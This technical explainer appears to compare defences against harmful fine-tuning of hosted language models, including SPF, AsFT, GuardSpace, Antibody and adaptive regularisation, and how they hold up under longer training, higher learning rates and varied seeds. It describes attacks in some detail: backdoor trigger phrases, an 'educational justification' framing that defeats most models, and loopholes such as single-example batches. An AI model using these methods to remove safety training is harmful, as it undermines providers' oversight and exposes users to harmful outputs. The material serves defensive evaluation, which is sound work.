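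More surprisingly, harmless data made the models safer than they had been before training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the steps that SPF doesn't change. Suppose one batch has the gradient (0.9, 0.2) and the next has (0.9, −0.2), where the second number is the part that affects safety. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the two effects on safety cancel. SPF keeps the 0.2 and deletes the −0.2, so the safety loss falls. Over hundreds of steps, the filter moves the model only towards refusal. This might also teach a model to refuse harmless requests, and tests of maths, database queries and general knowledge wouldn't necessarily reveal that.

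SPF also protected against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. When the three models were fine-tuned on database queries without SPF, the strongest automated jailbreak in the comparison succeeded every time on all of them. With SPF, it succeeded 12.9% of the time on Llama, 25.8% on Qwen and 33.6% on Mistral, in each case less often than before any fine-tuning.

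SPF's protection depends on the choice of safety example. When the example was a refusal about one kind of harm, such as cracking a WiFi password, SPF protected well against that kind and less reliably against others. General examples did about as well as the average of 64 varied ones. A provider that picks too narrow an example will therefore have less reliable protection against other harms, and the conflict test won't detect this because it uses the same example.

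On a mixture of maths and harmful examples, $k = 10$ directions were enough to bring ASR close to zero. With 100 or 1,000 directions, maths accuracy fell noticeably and training took much longer.

On the same kind of mixture, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama took 1.26 GPU-hours and SPF took 1.61, or 28% more. SPF needed one safety example and had an ASR of 0%. DeepAlign needed 256 safety examples and 1.98 GPU-hours, and had an ASR of 1.5%. Lisa needed 500 safety examples and 1.52 GPU-hours, and had an ASR of 12.6%.

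The overhead would be larger on many real jobs. Zhang and colleagues estimate the work per step as proportional to $B + k$, where $B$ is the batch size, compared with $B$ for ordinary training. At a batch size of 64 and $k = 10$, that is 16% more. OpenAI's sample job has a batch size of 1, so the same estimate gives eleven times the work of ordinary training. Although the estimate ignores constant factors, a service would probably still have to group small batches or reuse the safety directions for several steps.

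### AsFT: penalising movement off the alignment direction

SPF has to recompute its safety directions as the model changes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, fix a direction in advance by subtracting the weights of the base model from those of the aligned model:

$$d = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

This alignment direction records what the developer's training changed. The method splits the customer's weight change $\Delta W$ into a part along $d$ and a part perpendicular to it, and penalises the perpendicular part:

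$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|C_\perp \Delta W\|^2, \qquad C_\perp = I - d\,(d^\top d)^{-1} d^\top$$

AsFT is based on an experiment in which Yang and colleagues moved the weights of an aligned Llama-2-7B model in different directions and measured its safety. The model stayed safe over a wide range along the alignment direction, but lost its safety after a short distance in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They call the safe region a narrow basin, and AsFT tries to keep the model inside it.

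AsFT and SPF make nearly opposite assumptions about which weight changes are dangerous. Suppose safety training had changed only the second weight in the two-weight model. AsFT would penalise the movement of $0.9\eta$ in the first weight, which teaches the task, and allow the movement of $0.31\eta$ in the second, which undoes the safety training. SPF would do the reverse.

Yang and colleagues found that harmful updates in a real model are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They take the lower figure as a sign that harm lies off the alignment direction, but almost any two directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The method works only if harmful updates lie further off than useful ones. At a similarity of either 0.0006 or 0.0085, more than 99.99% of an update's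 squared length is perpendicular to the alignment direction, and AsFT penalises that part. If the projection uses a single direction, as those similarities do, AsFT comes close to a plain penalty on distance from the aligned model. The published formula could also mean a projection onto the whole column space of a weight matrix, which would restrict the customer's training less.

AsFT did well in the main comparison, in which Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 examples for 10 epochs. Safe LoRA, the closest competitor, projects the LoRA weights towards the alignment direction only after training. The figures are harmful scores (HS), except in the last column, which gives average fine-tuning accuracy (FA).

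| Harmful ratio | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Average FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 2.4 | 16.4 | 17.6 | 24.4 | 46.8 | 83.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 2.4 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 20.0 | 81.0 |
| AsFT | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 83.8 |

Safe LoRA was safer at two of the ratios, but it lowered accuracy by more than two points and its protection failed at 20%. Yang and colleagues suggest that projecting each layer after training disrupts features that the layers learned together.

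AsFT needs no safety examples, only the base model's weights, which a provider that trained its own model will have. The penalty depends only on the weights, so it requires no extra pass through the model, and the provider calculates $d$ once for all customers. The direction must be somewhat wrong, because the difference between a base model and its chat version also includes what the developer taught it about following instructions and holding a conversation. If the penalty restricts nearly all changes to the weights, these errors matter little for safety, but the penalty also limits how well the model learns the customer's task.

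### GuardSpace: leaving the response to harmful inputs unchanged

Some changes to a layer's weights, even large ones, leave its output on a given set of inputs exactly as it was. These changes make up the null space of those inputs. GuardSpace, a method from October 2025, makes use of them. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it splits the model's weights into components, freezes those that matter for safety, and restricts the new LoRA matrices with a null-space projector.

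Suppose every harmful input to a layer is a multiple of (1, 0). Any correction of the form

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & a \\ 0 & b \end{pmatrix}$$

turns (1, 0) into (0, 0), so the layer responds to harmful inputs as the aligned model did, however large $a$ and $b$ become. A harmless input of (1, 1) gets the full correction $(a, b)$. If every layer follows this rule, each layer also receives the same harmful inputs as before, and the aligned model's refusals to them survive the whole run.

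SPF limits the danger of each step but lets small errors build up, whereas an exact null space prevents any build-up on the inputs the provider has covered. A new harmful input that is not covered, such as (1, 0.1), receives a correction of $(0.1a, 0.1b)$, which grows with training and may eventually overturn a refusal. Collecting more harmful inputs closes such gaps but leaves fewer directions for the customer's task, the same difficulty that Gradient Immunity faces when its harmful examples come to span every direction. The projector depends on the aligned model and the provider's harmful inputs, so the provider could prepare it once and reuse it. Most of the added computation in each run would then come from applying the projection.

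### Antibody: weighting examples by how likely a refusal is

Filtering by direction treats the batch as a single update, although the harm in it may come from one example. The part of Antibody that runs during the customer's training gives every example its own weight. Nguyen and colleagues use the model itself to detect harmful examples, by comparing how likely it is to give the answer $y$ in the customer's file and how likely it is to give a generic refusal $y_r$ to the same prompt:

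$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

A safety-trained model should assign a higher probability to refusing a harmful prompt than to complying with it, which gives a low score $r$ and a small weight $w$. The weights in a batch add up to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply they differ. The experiments set $\tau$ to 1, which makes the weights proportional to the ratio of the two probabilities.

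Take the ten-example batch again. Say the model finds a refusal ten times as likely as the harmful answer, so the ratio is 0.1, and finds each benign answer 1.1 times as likely as a refusal. The ten ratios add up to 10, which gives the harmful example a weight of 0.01 and each benign example a weight of 0.11. Ordinary training would give all ten a weight of 0.1. The weighted average is

$$9 \times 0.11\,(1.0,\ 0.1) + 0.01\,(0,\ -4) = (0.99,\ 0.059)$$

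The second entry is now positive, so the update no longer conflicts with safety. The safety loss falls by $0.059\eta$, and the model learns slightly more from the benign examples than in ordinary training.

The program recalculates the weights at every step with the current model. As training goes on, the model assigns higher probability to the benign answers and their scores rise, while the harmful examples have too little weight to raise theirs. Nguyen and colleagues found that the two groups of scores overlapped somewhat before training and separated clearly afterwards. The same feedback could work in reverse if the model began to lose its refusals, and the refusal term in Antibody's alignment stage is meant to prevent this.

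### Antibody on four kinds of customer data

In the main test, Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on files with 20% harmful examples. Each cell shows HS, then FA.

| Customer's task | Ordinary SFT | Lisa | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 36.29 / 92.70 | 22.94 / 92.51 | 14.31 / 92.59 | 1.48 / 93.55 |
| AGNEWS | 34.57 / 85.40 | 20.93 / 84.50 | 15.88 / 86.70 | 1.24 / 87.30 |
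| GSM8K | 23.94 / 10.90 | 5.86 / 9.23 | 9.06 / 16.27 | 1.24 / 15.07 |
| AlpacaEval | 39.48 / 61.43 | 11.44 / 57.62 | 36.91 / 65.24 | 24.18 / 58.10 |

On film reviews, news articles and maths, Antibody left only about ten flagged answers out of 699. Its HS also hardly changed as the share of harmful examples in the file grew. On maths, it rose from 0.95 with no harmful examples to 1.29 when they made up a quarter of the file, whereas Booster's rose from 1.38 to 13.49.

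AlpacaEval is the exception, with an HS of 24.18, or about 169 flagged answers, which is much worse than Lisa's result. The longer training on this task, which may also have hurt Booster, gave each harmful example more chances to influence the model. The aligned model may also tend to refuse some of the general instructions, which would make benign and harmful scores harder to tell apart. The result comes from a single run, but the gap is too wide to dismiss as chance. It also matters commercially, because many customers want a general assistant with a house style rather than a film review classifier.

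An ablation on maths, which adds the parts of the method one at a time, gives an idea of what each contributes:

| Training | HS | FA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| With flatness in the alignment stage | 13.02 | 16.00 |
| With example weights added | 4.44 | 13.83 |
| With the refusal term added (full Antibody) | 1.24 | 15.07 |

The weights removed about two-thirds of the harm that flatness had left, but lowered accuracy by two points. The formula itself may cause some of that loss. The probability of a long answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so modest differences per token become enormous over the whole answer. If the model gives each token of one 100-token solution a probability of 0.9, and each token of another a probability of 0.8, the first solution is about 130,000 times as likely. If refusals were equally likely for both examples, the formula as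 it stands would give the first nearly all the weight, although both are honest. The model would then learn mainly from answers it was already more likely to produce.

The ablation doesn't test the weights with an ordinary aligned model, so a provider can't tell from it whether they would work without the compute-intensive alignment stage. The weights do seem to make up for a weaker alignment stage. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the alignment data from 4,972 examples to 1,000, the average HS over the three narrow tasks was 6.39 with Antibody and 39.34 with Booster.

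In another test, the adaptive penalty strength from Antibody's alignment stage reduced Booster's HS from 15.88 to 8.97 on news articles. Within full Antibody, it reduced HS only from 2.15 to 1.24 on maths, because the weights had already removed most of the harm.

### When Antibody's weights are wrong, and what they cost

Antibody's score measures how strongly the model tends to refuse, which is only a proxy for harm. If an organisation trains a classifier on violent passages, the model might tend to refuse many of the examples, and those examples would then count for little in training. The customer would receive a model that had learned from only part of the file, with no indication that this had happened. Examples that damage safety without looking harmful would keep their full weight, because nothing in their prompts makes a refusal likely.

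Nguyen and colleagues tested the scores on harmful examples from an unfamiliar source, a set of 100 that Qi and colleagues had collected. The scores again separated harmful from benign examples, and more clearly after training than before. This is encouraging, but the test did not measure how harmful the model became, and the examples were openly harmful, which is the easiest kind to recognise.

A more serious limit is that the weights in each batch must add up to 1, so an example's weight depends on how its score compares with the others in its batch. If every example in a batch is harmful, the model still trains on them at full strength. The same happens at a batch size of 1, where every example has a weight of 1 whatever its score. A provider would therefore need to control the batch size and use another defence against files that are mostly harmful. It could also compare the scores with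 a fixed threshold, but would then have to choose one that suits every customer.

Computing the weights lengthened a fine-tuning run from 0.26 to 0.46 hours on one GPU and added 2.4 GB of memory, because the program has to run refusals through the model as well as the customer's answers. Nguyen and colleagues call this increase minimal but list it as a limitation because it recurs with every job. For a thousand customers, the extra 12 minutes each would total 200 GPU-hours, far more than the 4.8 hours that Antibody adds once to the alignment stage.

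Hardening a model with Booster and then training it with Lisa takes less compute than Antibody and came close to matching it on Llama. Across three narrow tasks, the combination had an average HS of 1.84, compared with 1.32 for Antibody, and its accuracy was 2.7 points lower. On Gemma-2-9B the combination was safer, with an HS of 2.72 compared with 4.71, mainly because Antibody left an HS of 11.30 on film reviews. Lisa alone added no measurable time to a run in the same set-up, but it used about 14 GB more memory.

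SEAL, an earlier method for selecting data, does not rely on the model's refusals. It trains a separate selector for each customer's file and drops the lowest-ranked examples before fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues object that a hosted service would train a selector for every job and then discard it, and that the provider has to decide how many examples to drop without knowing how many are harmful.

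### Adaptive regularisation: raising the penalty on risky batches

In February 2026, Goel and colleagues proposed a method that keeps the KL penalty on departures from the aligned model's output probabilities, but changes its strength from batch to batch. A risk score $s_t$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = (1-\beta_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

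Suppose $\beta_{\min}$ is 0.1 and $\beta_{\max}$ is 0.9. A batch with a risk of 0.05 gets $\beta_t = 0.14$, and one with a risk of 0.9 gets 0.82. Dividing by the weight on the task loss gives penalty strengths $\lambda$ of about 0.16 and 4.6. The risky batch gets a penalty 28 times as strong, while the safe batch trains almost normally. This avoids the main weakness of a uniform penalty, provided that the score is accurate and that harmful and benign examples fall in different batches. If every batch contains one harmful example and nine benign ones, a single score per batch applies the same penalty to all ten. Scoring each example separately solves this problem.

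Goel and colleagues offer two ways to get the score. One is a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer will be harmful. They trained it with logistic regression on labelled examples and pooled predictions from different layers, because the most informative layer varied between models. Given a random harmful example and a random harmless one, such a probe ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time.

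The other source is a judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which grades the harmfulness of outputs from the reference model and the model in training on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge can detect harm that depends on context or on the answer. The probe processes only the prompt, so it would give a low score to a harmless question with a harmful answer.

On 300 purely harmful examples, adaptive regularisation kept ASR between about 2% and 9%, compared with about 97% for ordinary fine-tuning. Its lead over constrained SFT, which applies a fixed constraint concentrated on the first tokens, varied a great deal:

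| Model | Before training | Constrained SFT | Adaptive regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 1.4% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.1% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 8.7% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

The difference is about two answers in 300 on Llama-3.1-8B and zero on Llama-3.2-3B. The Qwen models benefited much more. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the average harmful score (from 0 to 1) was 0.065 with adaptive regularisation, 0.089 with constrained SFT and 0.629 with ordinary fine-tuning.

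This experiment provides little evidence about the benefit of adapting the penalty. When every example is harmful, a good risk score stays high throughout, so the method applies a strong, nearly constant penalty. The differences in the table may therefore reflect the kind of penalty more than its timing. A variable penalty should be more useful on mixed files, where it can let the model learn more from the benign batches.

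A backdoor attack comes closer to such a test. Goel and colleagues trained the models on 150 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 150 containing a secret phrase, paired with harmful answers. When they used the phrase, ASR on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 93.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 46.0% with constrained SFT and 13.0% with adaptive regularisation. Adaptive regularisation also had a large lead on three of the other four models. Its results were weaker against an attack that trained models to be absolutely obedient. ASR on the same Qwen model was 16.0% with adaptive regularisation, compared with 20.2% for constrained SFT and 22.8% without a defence. Prompts in that attack needn't be harmful, which may make the risk harder to detect.

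### When the risk score is wrong, and what it costs

A risk score that is too high wastes some of the customer's data, and one that is too low lets the attack through. Goel and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that the resulting loss of performance is at most proportional to the average error in the score. But the average error can be small even when the defence fails. If 10% of the batches are harmful and the score is 0 on all of them but correct everywhere else, the average error is only 0.1, yet the defence misses the entire attack.

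Smoothing can cause a similar failure. To avoid sudden changes in the penalty, the method can blend each new score with the previous ones. If the old average has a weight of 0.9 and the new score a weight of 0.1, a batch with a risk of 0.95 that follows a run of batches at 0.05 produces a smoothed score of 0.14, so a few scattered harmful batches would hardly raise the penalty.

The probe adds very little computing time. The judge adds much more, because the program has to generate answers during training and run them through a model with about 20 billion weights. The finished model uses neither, so they don't slow it down.

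The KL penalty also needs the aligned model's output scores for every token in the customer's file. Goel and colleagues compute these scores once and store them for reuse in later epochs, so the storage needed grows with the file. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so at two bytes per score, the scores for 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each take up about 51 GB. That is manageable, but with 100,000 examples the provider would do better to rerun the aligned model in each epoch.

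### Weighting individual tokens

Weighting whole examples works badly when an example is mostly useful but partly harmful. If 20 of the 200 tokens in an answer are harmful, giving the example full weight trains the model on them, and giving it no weight discards the 180 good tokens. DR-SFT works token by token, for files in which harmful content appears in otherwise benign examples.

The training loss makes this possible because it is already a sum over tokens. In general terms, a token-level defence gives each token its own weight $m_l$:

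$$-\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

Setting $m_l$ to 0 for the 20 harmful tokens and 1 for the rest keeps 90% of the answer, but finding the harmful tokens is difficult. STAR-DSS, a related method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, gets a signal for each token from guardrail models, which are classifiers built to detect harmful text. A guardrail model has to judge a partial answer at each point, and a passage may look harmless until a later sentence reveals its purpose. If the signal comes too late, the customer's model has already trained on the opening of the harmful passage, which may matter most for its refusals. A signal that is too sensitive also removes harmless tokens, so the model learns answers with gaps.

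Even perfect token weights leave some risk, because a token with a weight of 0 stays in the text the model reads when it predicts later tokens. Training therefore still teaches the model to carry on normally after harmful content. Scoring every token also adds compute to each job, although a provider with a fixed guardrail model could score the file once and reuse the weights in every epoch.

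## Testing the defence with longer training and other settings

Developers usually test a defence with a fixed number of epochs, one learning rate and a few kinds of customer data. Customers can change all of these, so a provider needs to find out which settings make the defence fail before a customer does.

### More epochs

The simplest way to vary the test is to train for longer. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SPF, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples and measured the attack success rate (ASR) after 5, 10 and 20 epochs. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with four defences that operate during the customer's run. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and training on refusals, and DeepAlign protects the opening tokens of an answer. SafeTune mixes refusals into the customer's file. BackdoorAlign mixes in refusals whose prompts contain a secret phrase,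 which the provider adds to users' prompts once the model is in service.

| Method | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| SafeTune | 25.4% | 36.3% | 64.7% |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 26.5% | 55.8% |
| BackdoorAlign | 10.0% | 15.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepAlign | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% |

The ASR with Lisa and DeepAlign at least doubled each time the number of epochs doubled, and it was still rising at 20 epochs. A provider that tested DeepAlign at 5 epochs and accepted any ASR below 5% would have approved it. A customer who then trained for 20 epochs would get a model that complied with about one in four harmful requests.

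A short test is even more misleading when the model was not very safe to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with 23.6% of harmful prompts before training. After 5 epochs of the attack with Lisa on, it complied with 18.5%, so it seemed to have become safer, but after 20 epochs it complied with 48.4%.

These attacks are short compared with those in other papers. At the batch size of 64 that Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments, 20 epochs on 100 examples takes only about 40 weight updates.

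Honest customers have good reason to train for longer, because accuracy on their tasks kept rising with the number of epochs. But longer training makes their models less safe too. For models trained on harmless database queries, the ASR with DeepAlign rose from 10.8% at 5 epochs to 25.0% at 20, while without a defence it rose from 28.5% to 45.0%. For models trained on maths problems, Lisa cut the ASR by 45% at 5 epochs but by only 18% at 20.

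SPF did much better in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues report that its ASR quickly approached zero as training continued, while Llama's maths score stayed above 84%. They say this happened on all their datasets, but that is hard to reconcile with the 24.0% ASR they report for Mistral after 5 epochs on harmful examples. SPF recalculates its safety directions at every step, so it could plausibly last longer than a fixed penalty, but the only evidence so far comes from its developers.

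### Four ways to prepare for an attacker

Lisa and DeepAlign act throughout the customer's fine-tuning run, whereas a defence that hardens the model beforehand cannot adjust once the run begins. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, asked how long the protection from hardening lasts. They reviewed fifteen defences and sorted their training objectives into four templates. Each template starts from an alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, which keeps the model refusing harmful prompts and performing ordinary tasks, and adds something to prepare the model for an attack.

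Six of the fifteen, including Vaccine, aim to keep the model aligned under any small disturbance:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances to the model's weights or internal representations that the provider prepares for, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks. Suppose $\Delta$ contains all weight changes up to a length of 0.1, and each step of an attack moves the weights by 0.001 in the same direction. The attack then reaches the edge of $\Delta$ after 100 steps.

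RepNoise tries to remove the information that an attacker would use:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta\, h(\theta) + \alpha\, R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$$

The minus sign rewards a high harmful loss $h$, and $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises useful structure in the model's representations of harmful text. The defence protects only the representations that exist when the provider applies it.

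Booster, TAR and Antibody's alignment stage simulate an attack and put a condition on the model that results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{the model after a simulated attack}$$

In Booster, $R$ penalises the attacker's progress. Another defence, CTRAP, uses the same template for nearly the opposite purpose. It trains the attacked model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error word, so that harmful fine-tuning makes the model unusable instead of leaving it safe.

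SEAM and SDD also try to make harmful training self-defeating, but without a simulation. They add a term that ties harmful learning to a loss of ability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$$

SEAM trains the model so that its gradients on harmful and ordinary data point in opposite directions. A step that lowers the harmful loss then raises the loss on ordinary tasks. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text. An attacker has to undo that training, which should damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

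The paper sorts some defences loosely. AntiDote, which trains against generated LoRA attacks, appears under small disturbances in one part and under simulated attacks in another, and KT-IPA combines two templates. The general argument doesn't depend on exact boundaries, because in every case the provider prepares for a limited attack and nothing enforces the protection once the attacker starts training. If a model leaves the protected region, the defence gives no reason to expect it to be safe, though the model isn't necessarily harmful.

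### Seventy-two attacks on defended models

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen: Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, VAA and SAM-unlearning. VAA gives extra weight to the refusals that a model forgets most easily, and SAM-unlearning is meant to stop a model from relearning harmful answers. The team applied each defence to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β, then attacked each defended model at three learning rates, making 72 runs in total.

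Each attack trained the model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. At 21 checkpoints, StrongREJECT measured harmfulness by grading answers from 0 to 1, and 600 multiple-choice questions measured general capability.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, by 0.372 on average. Counting any increase as a failure sets a low bar, since the smallest was only 0.022, so a comparison with undefended models is more useful to a provider. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. Almost all the benefit of every defence was gone after three epochs. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training as it did without a defence, so the defences often delayed the rise only slightly.

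VAA on Zephyr was the exception, with harmfulness no higher than 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the model was already much less capable than the undefended Zephyr before the attack, scoring 0.425 on general questions compared with 0.664. After the attack at the highest learning rate, it scored 0.378. The protection may therefore have come partly from the model being weaker. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that three epochs is a limited test, so they can't say whether VAA would hold under longer training.

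In some other runs, the attack made the model more harmful but less capable. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness with CTRAP on Zephyr rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, far from the collapse CTRAP aims for. VAA on Qwen3 came closer to collapse. Its harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and fell back to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the score from random guessing. With Vaccine on Llama-2, however, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and capability also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537.

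The experiment has some weaknesses. The team ran each attack with only one seed and did not test any defence like RepNoise. They also had to adapt SAM-unlearning, which was designed to remove dangerous biological knowledge. The paper presents its result as an effect of longer training, but every step in the first epoch used new harmful examples, so the amount of harmful data increased along with the training length. An attacker with 100 examples might not get the same result by training on them repeatedly.

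### How much of this applies to a hosted service

A customer fine-tuning a hosted model would struggle to reproduce this attack. The file contained only openly harmful examples, which even a simple content filter would probably notice. The training was also long. A file of 1,000 examples with 10% harmful data, trained for 20 epochs, shows the model harmful examples 2,000 times. Zloczower and colleagues passed that number after 250 of their 3,375 steps.

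A provider can also limit the number of steps, but a limit low enough to stop a slow attack may block honest customers with large files. Zhang and colleagues used at least 60,000 database queries. Five epochs on that many examples at a batch size of 64 take more than 4,600 updates, which is more than the whole attack in *A Few Steps Further*. The provider would also have to count steps across repeat jobs.

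The other advantage is that the provider can keep a defence running during fine-tuning. None of the six defences acted during the attack, whereas a hosted service can add a penalty or remove harmful gradients at every step. This isn't enough by itself, since the epoch-by-epoch results show that Lisa and DeepAlign both became less effective even though they were active throughout.

Defences that make a model self-destruct are a poor fit for a hosted service. They are meant to leave an attacker with a useless model, but a careless customer who paid to fine-tune on chat logs containing some abusive exchanges would get one too.

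### Higher learning rates

A higher learning rate can have the same effect as a lower one in far fewer steps. Nguyen and colleagues compared Booster with Antibody, which also works during the customer's run, at different learning rates and numbers of epochs. The customer's file contained maths problems and 20% harmful data.

As training increased from 10 to 100 epochs, the harmful score (HS) rose substantially with Booster but stayed below 10 with Antibody. Over 100 epochs the model saw harmful examples 20,000 times, not far short of the 27,000 in the attacks by Zloczower and colleagues, so this is a serious test of endurance. Antibody did worse on general instructions, where HS was 24.18 after 100 epochs. The same number of epochs did much less harm on maths, so long training alone can't explain that result, and the kind of data must matter too.

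Learning rate was a bigger problem. HS with Booster climbed quickly as the rate increased. With Antibody, HS didn't rise markedly until the rate reached 0.0001, ten times the standard setting. That rate isn't extreme, since Nguyen and colleagues used 0.0005, five times as much, to align the model before fine-tuning.

The same learning rate can also make for a stronger attack in another set-up. The factor that scales LoRA's correction was 0.125 for Nguyen and colleagues and 2 for Zloczower and colleagues. At the same learning rate, the larger factor moves the model's weights much further per step, perhaps ten times as far or more. A provider that uses a factor larger than 0.125 should therefore expect Antibody to fail at a learning rate below 0.0001, and has to find that rate on its own system.

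### Seeds and training details

Some claims have failed under much smaller changes. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined RepNoise and TAR, two defences that their developers had reported as resistant to harmful fine-tuning. According to Zloczower and colleagues, Qi's team overturned conclusions from the original evaluations by repeating the attacks with other random seeds, or by changing the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or fine-tuning data. An attacker doesn't need to be clever to make any of these changes, and a customer might make several of them by accident.

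A review by Casper and colleagues (2025), cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that developers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, but that the best defences withstood only several hundred when other researchers attacked them.

The defence should be tested with several random seeds because an attack may work on some training runs and not others. If an attack succeeds with 30% of seeds, a provider that tests one seed has a 70% chance of missing it. That chance falls to 34% with three seeds and 17% with five. Averaging the results would also hide the problem, because an attacker who submits the same file several times needs only one job to succeed. The provider should therefore look at the worst seed as well as the mean.

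### TamperBench: letting the attacker choose the settings

TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, searches for the most effective settings for each attack instead of using fixed ones. For most combinations of model and attack, it runs the attack 40 times with different learning rates, numbers of steps, schedules and prompt formats. It then reports the highest StrongREJECT score among the runs that stay within its limit on lost general ability. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, although 40 jobs from one customer might attract attention on a hosted service.

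The team ran nine kinds of attack on 21 models with up to 8 billion weights. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. One attack, which adds an "educational" justification to the harmful prompts and a short warning to the answers, gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. Customers of a hosted service control the text of the training examples, so they can run this attack without access to the weights. A few trials on larger models gave similar results, with scores of 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

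Hossain and colleagues then applied seven alignment-stage defences to three models, using the settings each defence's developers recommended. With four of them, including Booster and SDD, the average score under malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model and had no effect on the other two models.

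T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine that perturbs only some layers, and CTRL, which rewrites the training data, made the models much less capable and did little to stop the attacks. They cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and the average harmfulness after an attack was still at least 0.70. The comparison may be unfair to CTRL, since training on the same data without rewriting it damaged the model just as much.

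One experiment used an attack much more like contaminated customer data. It lasted at most 64 steps and only 2% of the data was harmful, which is at most about 20 harmful examples at the benchmark's usual batch size of 16. Hossain and colleagues also searched for the best settings for the defence, then let the attacker search again. Tuning Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The score for a version of TAR fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences.

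These results suggest that a well-tuned defence can protect some models from customers' mistakes, even if it fails against a determined attacker. They also show that the developer's default settings may work poorly on another model, so a provider should tune the defence on its own model before judging it.

### A test grid for a provider

The tests so far point to the settings a provider should vary. For a service that allows up to 20 epochs, a reasonable grid would be:

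| What to vary | Values |
|---|---|
| Harmful ratio | 0%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 100% |
| Learning rate | The default, and the lowest and highest a customer can choose |
| Customer's task | Short labels, maths problems, general instructions |
| Epochs | Checkpoints after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 |
| Defence | On and off |

A fully harmful file contains no customer task, so the grid has 39 combinations of ratio, learning rate and task. Running each with the defence on and off takes 78 training runs. At the speeds Nguyen and colleagues measured for a 7-billion-weight model with and without Antibody, the grid would take about 28 GPU-hours, plus time to test the checkpoints. A much larger model would need far more GPU time, but the provider has to run the grid only once for each base model and defence.

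The undefended runs and the ratio of 0% are the usual baselines. The grid should include general instructions because both Booster and Antibody did badly on them, and a provider that tested only film reviews and maths would miss this.

Checkpoints save a lot of computing, but they aren't a perfect substitute for separate short runs. Most schedules raise the learning rate at the start of a run and lower it towards the end. A checkpoint after 2 epochs of a 20-epoch run has therefore been trained with different learning rates from a model whose whole run lasted 2 epochs. The provider should repeat a few of the short runs separately, each with its own full schedule.

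The provider should then retest each of the combinations with the worst results, using at least five seeds, a larger file, and harmful examples from a source not used to build the defence. It should also try data without openly harmful text, such as identity-shift examples, and the attack that was strongest in TamperBench. It doesn't need to vary the optimiser, because customers can't choose it. Hossain and colleagues tried two alternatives to AdamW and found no stronger attacks.

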